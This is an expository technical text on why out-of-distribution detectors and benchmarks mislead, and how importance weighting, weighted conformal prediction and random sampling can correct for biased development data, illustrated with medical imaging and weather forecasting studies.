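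In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the object of interest instead. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis AUROC was about 6% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. After they darkened the heart in all the training images and retrained the networks, the AUROC was about 4% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. The squares were the same in both tests, so the change in the training images must have caused the reversal.

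The study covered 40 detection methods. On the real skin images, the AUROC of feature-based scores was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for artefacts whose colour differed from that of lesions. For scores based mainly on the network's outputs, the average drop was 1.5 points. Many of these output-based scores were poor at detecting colour charts of any colour, so the smaller drop doesn't make them better overall. The gap also appeared in photographs of metal nuts and pills, but those tests had only 16 and 18 images with ink.

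The classifier's accuracy was lower on images with the missed artefacts than on clean images, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink. A hospital that used such a score to catch errors would therefore accept some photographs on which its model is less reliable.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that this happens because the Mahalanobis score and similar scores give little weight to directions with high variance. In one layer of the skin network, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar ink colours tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change of colour can add little to the score. The training sample still has some influence on the weights, because the engineer estimates the variances from it. An archive in which all lesions had nearly the same colour might lead to different weights, but the study didn't test this.

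Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images did not reliably remove the effect, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five directions most sensitive to artefact colour before computing the score helped more. Anthony and colleagues identified these directions using colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap for ink. Using this correction requires example artefacts in colours both like and unlike a lesion, which an archive without artefacts can't supply.

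## Test sets that do not resemble production

Testing an outlier detector requires samples of both ordinary inputs and outliers. The ordinary inputs usually come from the development data and share its biases. Outliers are harder to sample because nobody can collect future inputs in advance, so researchers usually borrow another public dataset, such as images of house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-10. A borrowed dataset is free and already labelled, but it may look nothing like the outliers a clinic will receive, such as images from a broken camera or of a disease the model has no label for. Outliers may also be far more common in the test than in production.

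### How many flags are real

Suppose a detector flags 90% of outliers and 5% of ordinary inputs. If a share π of production inputs are outliers, the share of flags that are real outliers is

0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)]

| Outliers among inputs | Flags per 10,000 inputs | Real outliers among the flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
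| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on how common outliers are. Many benchmarks contain about as many outliers as ordinary inputs, so their results apply to conditions close to those in the top row. If only 1% of a clinic's photographs are outliers and the detector still catches 90% of them, its false alarms would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% of ordinary inputs before half of its flags were real. Some false alarms may still be useful, since the model may be wrong about an ordinary photograph too.

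### Outliers that belong to known classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that a dataset borrowed for outliers can easily contain some of them. A detector that accepts a picture of a known class is right, but if the picture is labelled an outlier, the benchmark counts this as a mistake. If a tenth of the outliers in a test set are mislabelled this way, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures would also accept about 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 would be about 9.5% instead of zero.

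*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, an outlier set for ImageNet that avoids this contamination. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), every picture was inspected by hand. With the contamination gone, many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. But *In or Out?* found that most detectors could not be relied on to work with any given classifier, and many detector-classifier combinations failed even simple "unit tests".

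An outlier set may differ from the ordinary pictures in style as well as in class, so a detector can score well by reacting to the style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tried to separate the two effects with a hand-checked set of new classes. Energy and other modern scores were clearly better at detecting ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in drawings and other artistic styles, than at detecting new classes. This held even when the two kinds of picture were about equally similar to ImageNet.

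In one example, three modern detectors scored an ordinary picture as more normal than 99% of the new-class pictures. A modest change to its appearance lowered that figure to 84% for the energy detector and about 61% for the other two, although the classifier's answer stayed the same. A hospital whose clinics use different cameras could therefore get many flags caused by camera differences, even though the benchmark result suggested that the detector was good at spotting new diseases.

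The choice of outlier set can matter more than the choice of detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on several outlier sets and reported the lowest FPR95 any detector achieved on each set.

| Outlier set | Lowest FPR95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | ViM |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Maha++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | – |

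The outliers in the last set come from ImageNet's validation images. They probably share the style of the ordinary pictures, which would leave a detector with fewer superficial differences to use. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that an engineer knows in advance which detector will be best for each set.

### Tuning on some outliers and testing on others

Many detectors have a threshold or other settings that researchers tune with examples of outliers. If the test outliers come from the same dataset, the result measures how well the detector recognises that dataset. To prevent this, Shafaei and colleagues proposed OD-test, which uses one dataset as the ordinary inputs, a second as outliers for tuning and a third as outliers for testing. For example, researchers might take a detector whose ordinary inputs are handwritten digits, tune it with pictures of clothing and test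 it with photographs of animals.

The researchers ran more than 10,000 experiments, rotating the datasets through the three roles. A neural network trained directly to separate ordinary inputs from the tuning outliers was almost perfect on new examples from the same two datasets. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%, because it had learned the difference between the first two datasets specifically. In general, testing with two datasets most overstated the performance of the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

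No published method did very well. ODIN, which slightly alters each input and then thresholds a rescaled softmax probability, did best on larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Raw-pixel distance to the nearest training images worked well for small pictures of digits and clothing but fell towards chance for larger photographs. A density model did worse than guessing in some settings.

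These tests deliberately used equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, and Shafaei and colleagues left users to adjust for the true proportions. For example, if a detector is 78% accurate on such a test and makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of input, and 1% of production inputs are outliers, only 3.5% of the inputs it flags in production will be outliers.

The accuracies are dated, since the methods are from 2018 or earlier, but the procedure is still worth copying. It also applies to scores with nothing to tune. An engineer who compares 21 scores on one outlier set and keeps the best one has used that set for tuning, so she needs different outliers to evaluate it.

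### A different winner for each kind of outlier

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) built BROAD, a benchmark with twelve outlier sets of five kinds. Besides new classes, it includes adversarial images, computer-generated images, images degraded by blur, noise, snow or excess brightness, and photographs that show two known classes at once, such as a dog beside a cat. The table gives AUROC for some of the scores they tested on a vision transformer, a common type of image network.

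| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Damaged | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

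The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers was the best single score for damaged and adversarial pictures, but it did much worse than guessing for pictures with two classes. Performance also depended on the network, with the last-layer version having the best average of any single score on the transformer but the third-worst on a ResNet-50.

An engineer who knows roughly which outliers to expect can use such a table directly. For a fixed set of ordinary inputs, the AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is:

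AUROC = Σ_t w_t × AUROC_t

If the figures above apply to a clinic whose outliers are all either new diseases or damaged pictures, the last-layer Mahalanobis score is better when more than about 60% of the outliers are new diseases. Otherwise, the all-layer version is better. A benchmark with only new classes would always favour the last-layer version.

The combination in the table fits a density model to the values of eight scores on ordinary images that the network classified correctly. It rarely beat the best single score for a given kind of outlier, but it never failed badly, and its average AUROC was 0.84, against 0.78 for the single score with the best average. It is a sensible choice when the kind of outlier is unknown, though the slowest version took up to 14 times as much computation as running the classifier once. A version with five fast scores added at most 25% to the classifier's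 computation and did nearly as well.

Benchmarks disagree on what counts as an outlier. In BROAD, a detector should flag a photograph that shows two known classes, because no single label is right. Li and colleagues counted similar pictures as ordinary, so low confidence on them improves a score's result in BROAD and lowers it in their test. A hospital would have to decide how to handle a photograph that shows a mole and a melanoma side by side.

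*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tests many detectors on a user's own network and gives a separate result for each kind of outlier. The demonstration used a small network trained on handwritten digits. GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, had the highest AUROC for digits with added noise, at 0.89. For digits with inverted colours its AUROC was 0, meaning that GradNorm rated practically every inverted digit as more normal than every ordinary one. Reversing the score would fix this but would lower the AUROC for noise to 0.11.

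Some of the other disagreements in the demonstration may come from a programming error. Energy and the maximum logit should rank inputs almost identically, but their AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.18 on Japanese characters and 0.65 and 0.35 on noise. The two AUROCs added up to 1 in all five tests shown, as they would if the program had reversed one of the scores. Reversal can't explain GradNorm's change from 0.89 to 0, because it would affect every kind of outlier.

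### Leaving out a whole source

Tests of the model itself can mislead in a similar way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity compared two ways of testing the same kind of classifier, one that labels prompts to a language model as malicious or harmless. The data came from 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts, a little under half of them malicious.

The usual way to test a classifier that detects malicious prompts is to hold out some prompts from the collections used in training. Tested this way, a simple classifier that used the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when the classifier was trained on all the collections but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless prompt looks more suspicious than a randomly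 chosen malicious one therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Across four language models, leaving out whole collections lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

A classifier can label prompts correctly by recognising from their format which collection they came from. After Fomin merged two similar collections, 17 remained, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so in those 11 the source determines the label. A separate classifier identified the source of 89% of prompts from the same activations. Collections with both kinds of prompt also showed large drops, however, so recognising the source can't be the whole explanation.

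One of the harmless collections consists of office emails from Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the held-out emails when it had trained on others from the same collection, but 17.4% when it had trained on none of the collection. The two tests used different samples of emails, so the comparison isn't exact. At the higher rate, nearly all flags would be false alarms in an office where malicious messages are rare.

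The 0.912 may slightly underestimate how well any one classifier does. It comes from pooling the scores of different classifiers, one for each omitted collection, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy within individual collections, which avoids this problem, also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

The right test depends on where production inputs will come from. If they will come from the same sources as the dataset, in the same proportions, the ordinary split is fair. If the hospital plans to send its model to new clinics, it should leave out one clinic at a time, as a mapmaker leaves out whole fields. Fomin warns that such a test still understates the drop in performance if the sources were all built the same way. For example, if every clinic in the test photographs only the lesions its doctors find worrying, leaving out one clinic won't reveal that plain moles are missing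 from all of them.

### What an average can hide

Across many models, higher accuracy on ordinary data often goes with higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers take this as evidence that models seldom rely on misleading cues. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can reverse within large parts of the same test data.

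They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted examples for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. For one set of wildlife-camera pictures, the correlation across models was 0.89 on the whole test set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays from a new source, it was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Such subsets were much smaller in other datasets. In PACS, the subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the shifted images.

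Three-quarters of a test set can show the opposite pattern from the whole set. In a small invented example, model B is more accurate than model A on ordinary images, and both are tested on 1,000 shifted ones.

| | Images | Right with model A | Right with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subset | 770 | 539 (70%) | 508 (66%) |
| Other images | 230 | 92 (40%) | 184 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 631 (63%) | 692 (69%) |

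Model B wins overall because of its large lead on the 230 other images, although most patients would be better off with model A.

A search for a negative correlation may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models not used in the search, and the correlation stayed negative. For the chest X-rays, they also used different families of network for the search and the check, which weakened the correlation but did not change the conclusion. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the search had not merely collected difficult images.

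Distance scores did not identify these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues used the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to pick the images furthest from the ordinary data, and the correlation usually stayed positive. Unusual appearance is therefore a poor guide to where the better model will do worse. For the X-rays, patient records gave some clues, since one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). But most datasets lack such records, and without them it is hard to say what the images in a subset have in common.

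Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on "misspecified" benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can rely on every correlation in its training data, including accidental ones, and still do well on the shifted data. Such a test can't show whether the model would still work if an accidental correlation disappeared. In their example, which resembles the ruler beside the melanoma, a model learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, so it could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

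They recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which rules out many popular image benchmarks. The advice makes sense for testing whether a model relies on cues like the tube. It is less suitable for estimating average accuracy in production, where the same cues may well persist. A hospital needs a representative sample to estimate average accuracy and a deliberately unrepresentative one, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes, to test whether the model relies on the tube.

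### Testing the detectors again in a new domain

If no benchmark can identify the right detector in advance, an engineer can test several on a few labelled examples from where she will use it. Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tried this in *SABRE* with nine detectors that all used the same CLIP network. They compared the detectors' results on everyday photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue, where five types of tissue counted as ordinary and three others as outliers. The table shows AUROC for four of the detectors. The outliers for everyday photographs were pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

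| Detector | Everyday photographs | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Similarity to class names | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Energy was the best detector on photographs, but on tissue images its scores made outliers look slightly more normal than ordinary samples. Mahalanobis distance was moderately good on photographs and the best of the nine detectors on tissue images. A version of CLIP trained on biomedical images improved the results on tissue, but the confidence scores were still the weakest.

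SABRE measures each detector's AUROC, A, on labelled examples from the new domain and gives the detector a weight of

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 0.5 gets no weight. Language models then choose up to three detectors for each image, and the program takes a weighted average of their scores.

On the bowel tissue, the unweighted average of all nine detectors had an AUROC of 0.686, because the reversed detectors cancelled part of the useful signal. Weighting the detectors raised it to 0.787. SABRE reached 0.763 with an average of 2.6 detectors per image. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766, so the improvement came from the labelled examples, and the language models added nothing to accuracy here.

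Wisell and Sekeh note that SABRE approaches but generally doesn't beat the best single detector, which had an AUROC of 0.799 on this tissue. They add that it can't help where every detector fails, as on a collection of stomach tissue where all nine had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.54.

They usually used 150 labelled images but report that 50 were enough. Fifty is probably too few to judge detectors near the borderline. With 25 ordinary images and 25 outliers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.46 would appear better than chance about three times in ten. In their own test, a sample of 50 ruled out four detectors but a sample of 100 only three, and SABRE's accuracy didn't rise steadily with more labels.

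The labelled outliers also came from the same three tissue types as the test outliers, an overlap that OD-test forbids. The results therefore show that a small sample can identify the detectors that work for known kinds of outlier, but a new kind might need different ones. Half of each labelled sample was outliers, which is easy to arrange in an experiment. If 1% of a clinic's photographs are outliers, a doctor would have to look through about 7,500 to find the 75 needed for a sample of 150.

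## Correcting for sampling bias, and what cannot be corrected

An engineer who knows how selection distorted her development data can undo part of the damage by counting some cases more than others. The importance weight of an input is

w(x) = p(x) / p_dev(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1|x)

where p(x) is its frequency in production and the second form follows from the selection identity. An input with half the average chance of selection gets a weight of 2. For any quantity h, such as an error or a flag, the weighted average over the development data equals the plain average over production:

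E_dev[w(x) h(x,y)] = E_prod[h(x,y)]

This holds under two conditions. Selection must depend only on what the records contain, so that archived cases with a given x have the same mix of answers as other cases with that x. Every kind of production input must also have some chance of selection, because reweighting cannot make up for inputs that are never selected.

### Ten people who stand for a fifth of the patients

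In the two-group example, dividing each group's share of production by its share of the development data gives a weight of 0.80/0.99 = 0.81 for A and 0.20/0.01 = 20 for B. The threshold flags 4% of A and 97% of B, so the weighted flag rate is

0.81 × 0.99 × 4% + 20 × 0.01 × 97% = 22.6%

The clinics would see this rate, and the engineer can calculate it before anyone installs the program if she knows each group's share of the production data.

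She pays for the correction in precision. Kish's formula of 1965 gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would carry about as much information. For 1,000 development cases it is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (990 × 0.81² + 10 × 20²) ≈ 215

The formula is a rule of thumb that works best if the quantity varies about equally in both groups. The engineer's conclusions about B still rest on ten people. One wrong diagnosis among them raises the weighted error rate by 2 percentage points, while one in A raises it by 0.08. Even if the model gets all ten right, its true error rate on B could plausibly be as high as 26%.

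A weighted threshold is just as fragile. To flag 5% of production, she needs the photographs above the threshold to have a total weight of 50, which is the weight of two and a half members of B. If the highest scores all belong to B, the threshold for the whole region will depend on two or three photographs.

Weights can also correct the training loss, but extreme weights may make the model worse. Le Folgoc and colleagues trained networks on 1,407 lung nodules from CT scans, about a quarter of them malignant, using an assumed population rate of one malignant nodule in 1,000. One network trained with weights found none of the malignant nodules in the held-out data. The weights were meant to favour benign predictions, since calling every nodule benign would be right 99.9% of the time in such a population. However, the network also became worse at ranking malignant nodules above benign ones.

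Their alternative replaces the usual training target, log p(y|x), with

log p(y|x) − log p(y)

where p(y) is the average probability that the model gives to label y across the population. The subtraction removes the credit a model gets for knowing that most nodules are benign. The same network then found 33% of the malignant nodules. The method is designed for selection on the diagnosis, and the engineer has to know the true prevalence.

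### A forecast that looked too dry

Weighting is easiest to check when researchers have both a biased sample and a representative one. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, trained a generative model to predict radar images of rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead from satellite pictures. Heavy rain is rare, so researchers in this field often favour rainy cases when they build a dataset. Metzl and colleagues kept each completely dry sequence with a probability of 0.4% and kept every very wet one, and they recorded each sequence's probability of being kept. They also drew a random test set of the same size, 122,644 sequences.

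The table shows the model's frequency bias, the number of pixels where it forecast rain divided by the number where rain fell. A value of 1 is ideal. The thresholds are in dBZ, a unit of radar reflectivity.

| Rain at or above | Random test set | Rain-rich test set | Rain-rich set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dBZ (light) | 1.541 | 0.688 | 1.540 |
| 30 dBZ (moderate) | 0.747 | 0.245 | 0.735 |
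| 38 dBZ (strong) | 0.687 | 0.233 | 0.667 |

The model forecast light rain 54% too often, but on the rain-rich test set it appeared to do so 31% too rarely. A developer who trusted that result would have made the model forecast more rain. Metzl and colleagues showed how this could happen by varying a setting that strengthens the influence of the satellite picture. On the rain-rich set, most scores were best at the highest value, at which the model forecast strong rain 6.5 times as often as it occurred in the random set. The weighted scores were best at the lowest value, as were the scores on the random set.

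Selection here depended on the outcome, so this was not covariate shift. Suppose rain follows a certain cloud pattern one time in ten, and a dataset includes every rainy case but only one dry case in ten. Rain then follows the pattern in 53% of the dataset's cases. No weight based on the clouds alone could correct this, because the rainy and dry cases have the same clouds. Metzl and colleagues instead weighted each case by 1/a(y), where a(y) is its recorded chance of selection given the rain y that fell. Such weights work whether selection depends on the input, the outcome or both, provided the chances were recorded and none was zero. Metzl and colleagues say this requirement rules out SEVIR, a widely used collection of weather events.

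The agreement in the table is close because the researchers chose the selection rule themselves and had exact weights. An old hospital archive rarely includes a record of how its data were selected.

Weighting the test set also leaves open how to choose the training set. A second model, trained on a random sample, over-forecast light rain less than the model trained on rain-rich data (1.379 against 1.541). But the rain-rich model was better at predicting where rain fell, on both test sets. Metzl and colleagues call this a trade-off, though they trained each model only once. The result supports requiring representative data for testing but not for training, the proposal that Delseny and colleagues' group found so controversial.

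### Weights that nobody recorded

Without recorded chances, an engineer can estimate weights by comparing archive inputs with unlabelled production inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, use a common method. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and convert its probabilities into a weight:

w(x) = [P(production|x) / P(archive|x)] × (n_archive / n_production)

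With equal numbers from each set, a well-trained classifier would assign a probability of 0.952 to a member of B coming from production. The odds are 0.952/0.048 ≈ 20, which is the right weight.

Estimated weights can be very wrong for unusual inputs, so Hennhöfer and Preisach replace the lowest and highest 5% with less extreme values. This makes the estimates steadier, but it can also remove the correction. Only 1% of the development data belong to B, so if the engineer clipped at the 95th percentile of the development weights, B's weight would fall from 20 to 0.81, which would undo the correction.

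The ratio is also hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, as noted in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), a study of records with missing values, but its experiments got close to the intended coverage with approximate ratios. A useful check is to reweight one sample and train a new classifier to distinguish it from the other. If the classifier can still tell them apart easily, the weights are poor.

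An older approach didn't need production inputs. In *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. They merged several overlapping data sources and counted how often each example appeared. If most patients of a certain age appear in several registers, few are probably missing, but if most appear in only one, many probably are. Chung and colleagues then gave more weight to the thinly covered regions or filled them with artificial examples, which improved several models. The method assumes that the sources are independent samples. If plain moles are missing from every register because doctors don't refer them, the method can't detect that they are missing.

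### Shifted inputs and missing diagnoses

An archive may also hold photographs without diagnoses. Doctors order a biopsy only for some lesions, so errors are visible only for patients whom somebody chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's average loss at a new site when this problem and covariate shift occur together. Let L be the loss on a case, D equal 1 if its true answer is known, and π(x) be the chance that the answer is known for input x. The average loss at the new site is then

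E_archive[ w(x) × (D / π(x)) × L ]

The first factor corrects the mix of inputs, and the second corrects for missing labels. If a type of lesion has a weight of 20 and doctors biopsy one in four of these lesions, each biopsied case counts 20 × 4 = 80 times.

Ulichney and Coston rely on four assumptions:

- whether an answer is known depends only on recorded features
- the relation between input and answer is the same at both sites
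- every kind of input has some chance of a known answer
- the weights have an upper limit

Multiplying two estimated weights makes the result unstable, so they add a second model, μ(x), that predicts the loss from the input. Their estimate is

(1/n_new) Σ_new μ(x) + (1/n_archive) Σ_labelled [w(x) / π(x)] × [L − μ(x)]

The first term averages the predicted loss over the new site's inputs, and the second corrects that average using labelled cases. Suppose μ predicts an error rate of 5% for A and 30% for B. In a clinic with 80% A and 20% B, the first term is 10%. If the labelled cases show that the error rate in B is 20%, the second term subtracts 0.2 × (30% − 20%) = 2%, leaving 8%.

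The correction averages zero if μ is right, whatever the weights are, and it removes any error in μ if the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is usually much smaller than either error.

Ulichney and Coston tested this on records from American intensive care units, with one hospital as the archive and three others as new sites. In the main test they simulated the outcomes, so the true loss was known, and made them increasingly scarce for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their estimate had the least bias at all three sites. Methods that corrected only one problem were biased, and so was simple weighting by both factors. The advantage in total error was less consistent. At two sites a simpler method did about as well, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

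The study also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods sometimes gave quite different answers, but nobody could check which was right because the untested patients had no results to compare against.

In a further simulation, an unrecorded variable influenced both the outcome and the chance that the outcome was known. Every method, including the paper's own, became more biased as this influence grew. An engineer can't test for such a variable with the data she has.

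### Prediction intervals and alarms with weights

Conformal intervals lost their guarantee when selection removed some cell counts from the development images. If selection depends only on the input and removes nothing completely, weights can restore it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the absolute error of each validation case i the share

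w(x_i) / [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)]

of the total weight. The new input x has a weight too, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the smallest value such that errors up to that value hold at least 90% of the total weight.

One test of weighted prediction intervals used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits and a test set resampled to shift two of the five predictors. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Intervals weighted with the exact weights contained it 90.8% of the time, but their coverage varied more from split to split. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) connects this variation to Kish's formula for effective sample size. With 1,000 cases from the two-group sample, coverage would typically vary by about 2 percentage points between validation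 sets, instead of 1 for an unbiased sample of that size.

When there are too few cases, the method can give an infinitely wide interval. Suppose the validation set has only 100 cases, 99 from A and one from B. Their weights add up to 100, and a new patient from B has a weight of 20, which is 20/120, or 17%, of the new total. This exceeds the 10% of weight that the interval may leave out, so the interval has no limits. A doctor can't use such an interval, but one person from B is too little evidence for a narrower one.

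The coverage guarantee is an average over all production cases and all validation sets. If production is 80% A and 20% B, intervals that cover 95% of A and 70% of B satisfy a 90% guarantee, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that coverage can also fall short for a particular validation set, even with the true weights, if the weights have no upper limit. Learned weights can fail badly at realistic sample sizes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, uses the same kind of weights for label shift, where they depend on the label instead of the input.

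The same arithmetic can disable an outlier alarm. Hennhöfer and Preisach study alarms based on a weighted p-value, which is roughly the share of ordinary production cases with a score at least as high as the new one:

p-value = [Σ_i w(x_i) × 1(s_i ≥ s) + w(x)] / [Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x)]

Here s is the new input's OOD score, s_i are the scores of the validation cases, and 1(s_i ≥ s) equals 1 if s_i is at least s and 0 otherwise. The program flags the input if the p-value is at most 0.05. But the numerator includes the new input's own weight, so the p-value can't fall below w(x) / [Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x)]. For a member of B and the 100 validation cases above, that minimum is 0.17. So although the unweighted threshold flagged nearly everything from B, the weighted test can't flag anything from B with a sample this small. If B is a make of camera, the program could never flag a carpet photographed with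 it.

One remedy is to multiply the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. The carpet then has a 30% chance of being flagged, and running the program again may change the result. Hennhöfer and Preisach prefer to smooth the weighted validation scores into a continuous curve and read the p-value from the curve. In their experiments, smoothing restored detection where the plain version flagged nothing, but it loses the guarantee for small samples.

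### Refusing inputs in proportion to the evidence

A cautious engineer could use the weights to decide when the model should answer at all. Let c(x) be the average cost of acting on the model's answer to input x, in units chosen so that the average cost over the development data is at most 1. The program uses the answer with probability

π(x) = min(1, d × p_dev(x) / p(x)) = min(1, d / w(x))

and otherwise sends the case to a person. (This π is unrelated to the chance of a known answer above.) The constant d sets how much risk the engineer accepts. Since π(x) never exceeds d × p_dev(x)/p(x), the expected cost of the answers used in production satisfies

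Σ p(x) π(x) c(x) ≤ Σ p(x) × [d × p_dev(x) / p(x)] × c(x) = d × Σ p_dev(x) c(x) ≤ d

The loss from the answers used is at most d times the limit set on the development data, no matter how the errors are spread over the inputs. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know which inputs the model gets wrong.

With d = 1, the program always answers for group A, because 0.99/0.80 is more than 1. For group B it answers 0.01/0.20 = 5% of the time. Suppose the model makes errors on 5% of the development data and, in the worst case, is wrong about everyone in B. If it answered for everybody, it would be wrong about 23% of production cases. Under the rule, it gives wrong answers in about 4% of cases. But the rule also sends 19% of all patients to a doctor, and would do so even if the model were right about all of B.

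The best d depends on the cost k of a referral. The limit on the total cost is

d + k × Σ p(x) [1 − π(x)]

For these two groups, d = 0.81 gives the lowest limit whenever a referral costs between 1 and 100 times the limit on average development cost. At this value of d, the program still answers for everyone in A but for only 4% of B.

The rule also distinguishes the two kinds of lesion that a density score confused. A pale melanoma is rare in both production and the archive, but it was more likely than average to be selected, so with d = 1 the program always answers. A plain mole is common in production but rare in the archive, so the program answers only 1.4% of the time. The rule therefore protects against unknown errors on plain moles, which are a large group, but gives no special warning about pale melanomas, which are rare and dangerous.

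The rule has several weaknesses. For every kind of input that occurs in the archive, the program answers at least occasionally and chooses at random when to refuse, so two identical patients may be treated differently. Random choice makes sense as a defence against the worst possible pattern of errors, but a hospital would find it hard to explain. The rule also needs an accurate forecast of the production distribution. If the inputs include a date, every new photograph differs from the archive, and the program will refuse almost everything unless the engineer removes the date. The rule makes no use of evidence that the model works well on other distributions, and the proof doesn't cover cases where the program's answers affect which inputs arrive later. When a common group is rare in the archive, it may be better to ask a doctor to label some of its members than to keep refusing them.

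The proof also uses the same cost c(x) for both distributions. In the sedative example, the hidden gene variant makes the cost at a given x far higher in production than in the trial. The inputs look the same in both, so every ratio is 1, and with d = 1 the program answers for everybody.

### Drawing the sample at random

A random sample of production inputs, with a true answer for each, avoids the need for weights. To estimate an error rate e to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

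n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

cases. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 456. The number hardly depends on the size of the region. By Kish's formula, the hospital would need about 2,100 weighted cases from the two-group development data for the same precision, and the weights would also have to be right.

About 91 of the 456 patients would come from group B. That is far more than ten, but the hospital would need about 456 patients from B to get the same margin for B alone, or more if the model does worse there. It could also sample the cases flagged by an OOD score more heavily. This helps direct the doctors' time, and it doesn't bias the estimate as long as the hospital records each case's chance of selection and weights the case by the inverse of that chance.

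The difficult part is getting the true diagnoses. If doctors follow up only the lesions that worry them, the lesions with known diagnoses are no longer a random sample, and the hospital has the missing-answer problem again. It has to follow up the moles that look harmless as well, perhaps with a second photograph a year later instead of a biopsy.

Random sampling can support a model's predictions as well as its test. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) applies the methods of national statistics offices to a fixed population, such as the region's 100,000 lesions. The sampling plan must be known and must give every member a chance above zero of being selected. The engineer then splits the sample at random, trains on one part and measures errors on the other. For a simple random sample and split, a lesion's expected prediction is the same whether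 it is in the test part or outside the sample. Zhang and colleagues call this representative training, and it lets the engineer use the errors she measures on the test part to estimate the errors on lesions outside the sample.

The method repeats the split many times, averages the resulting predictions for the unsampled members, and subtracts the average error on the test parts. For example, if the model predicts melanoma in 3% of test cases on average and the true rate in the sample is 2%, the method lowers the average prediction for the rest of the population by one percentage point. Over repeated sampling, the corrected total is exactly unbiased, however poor the model is.

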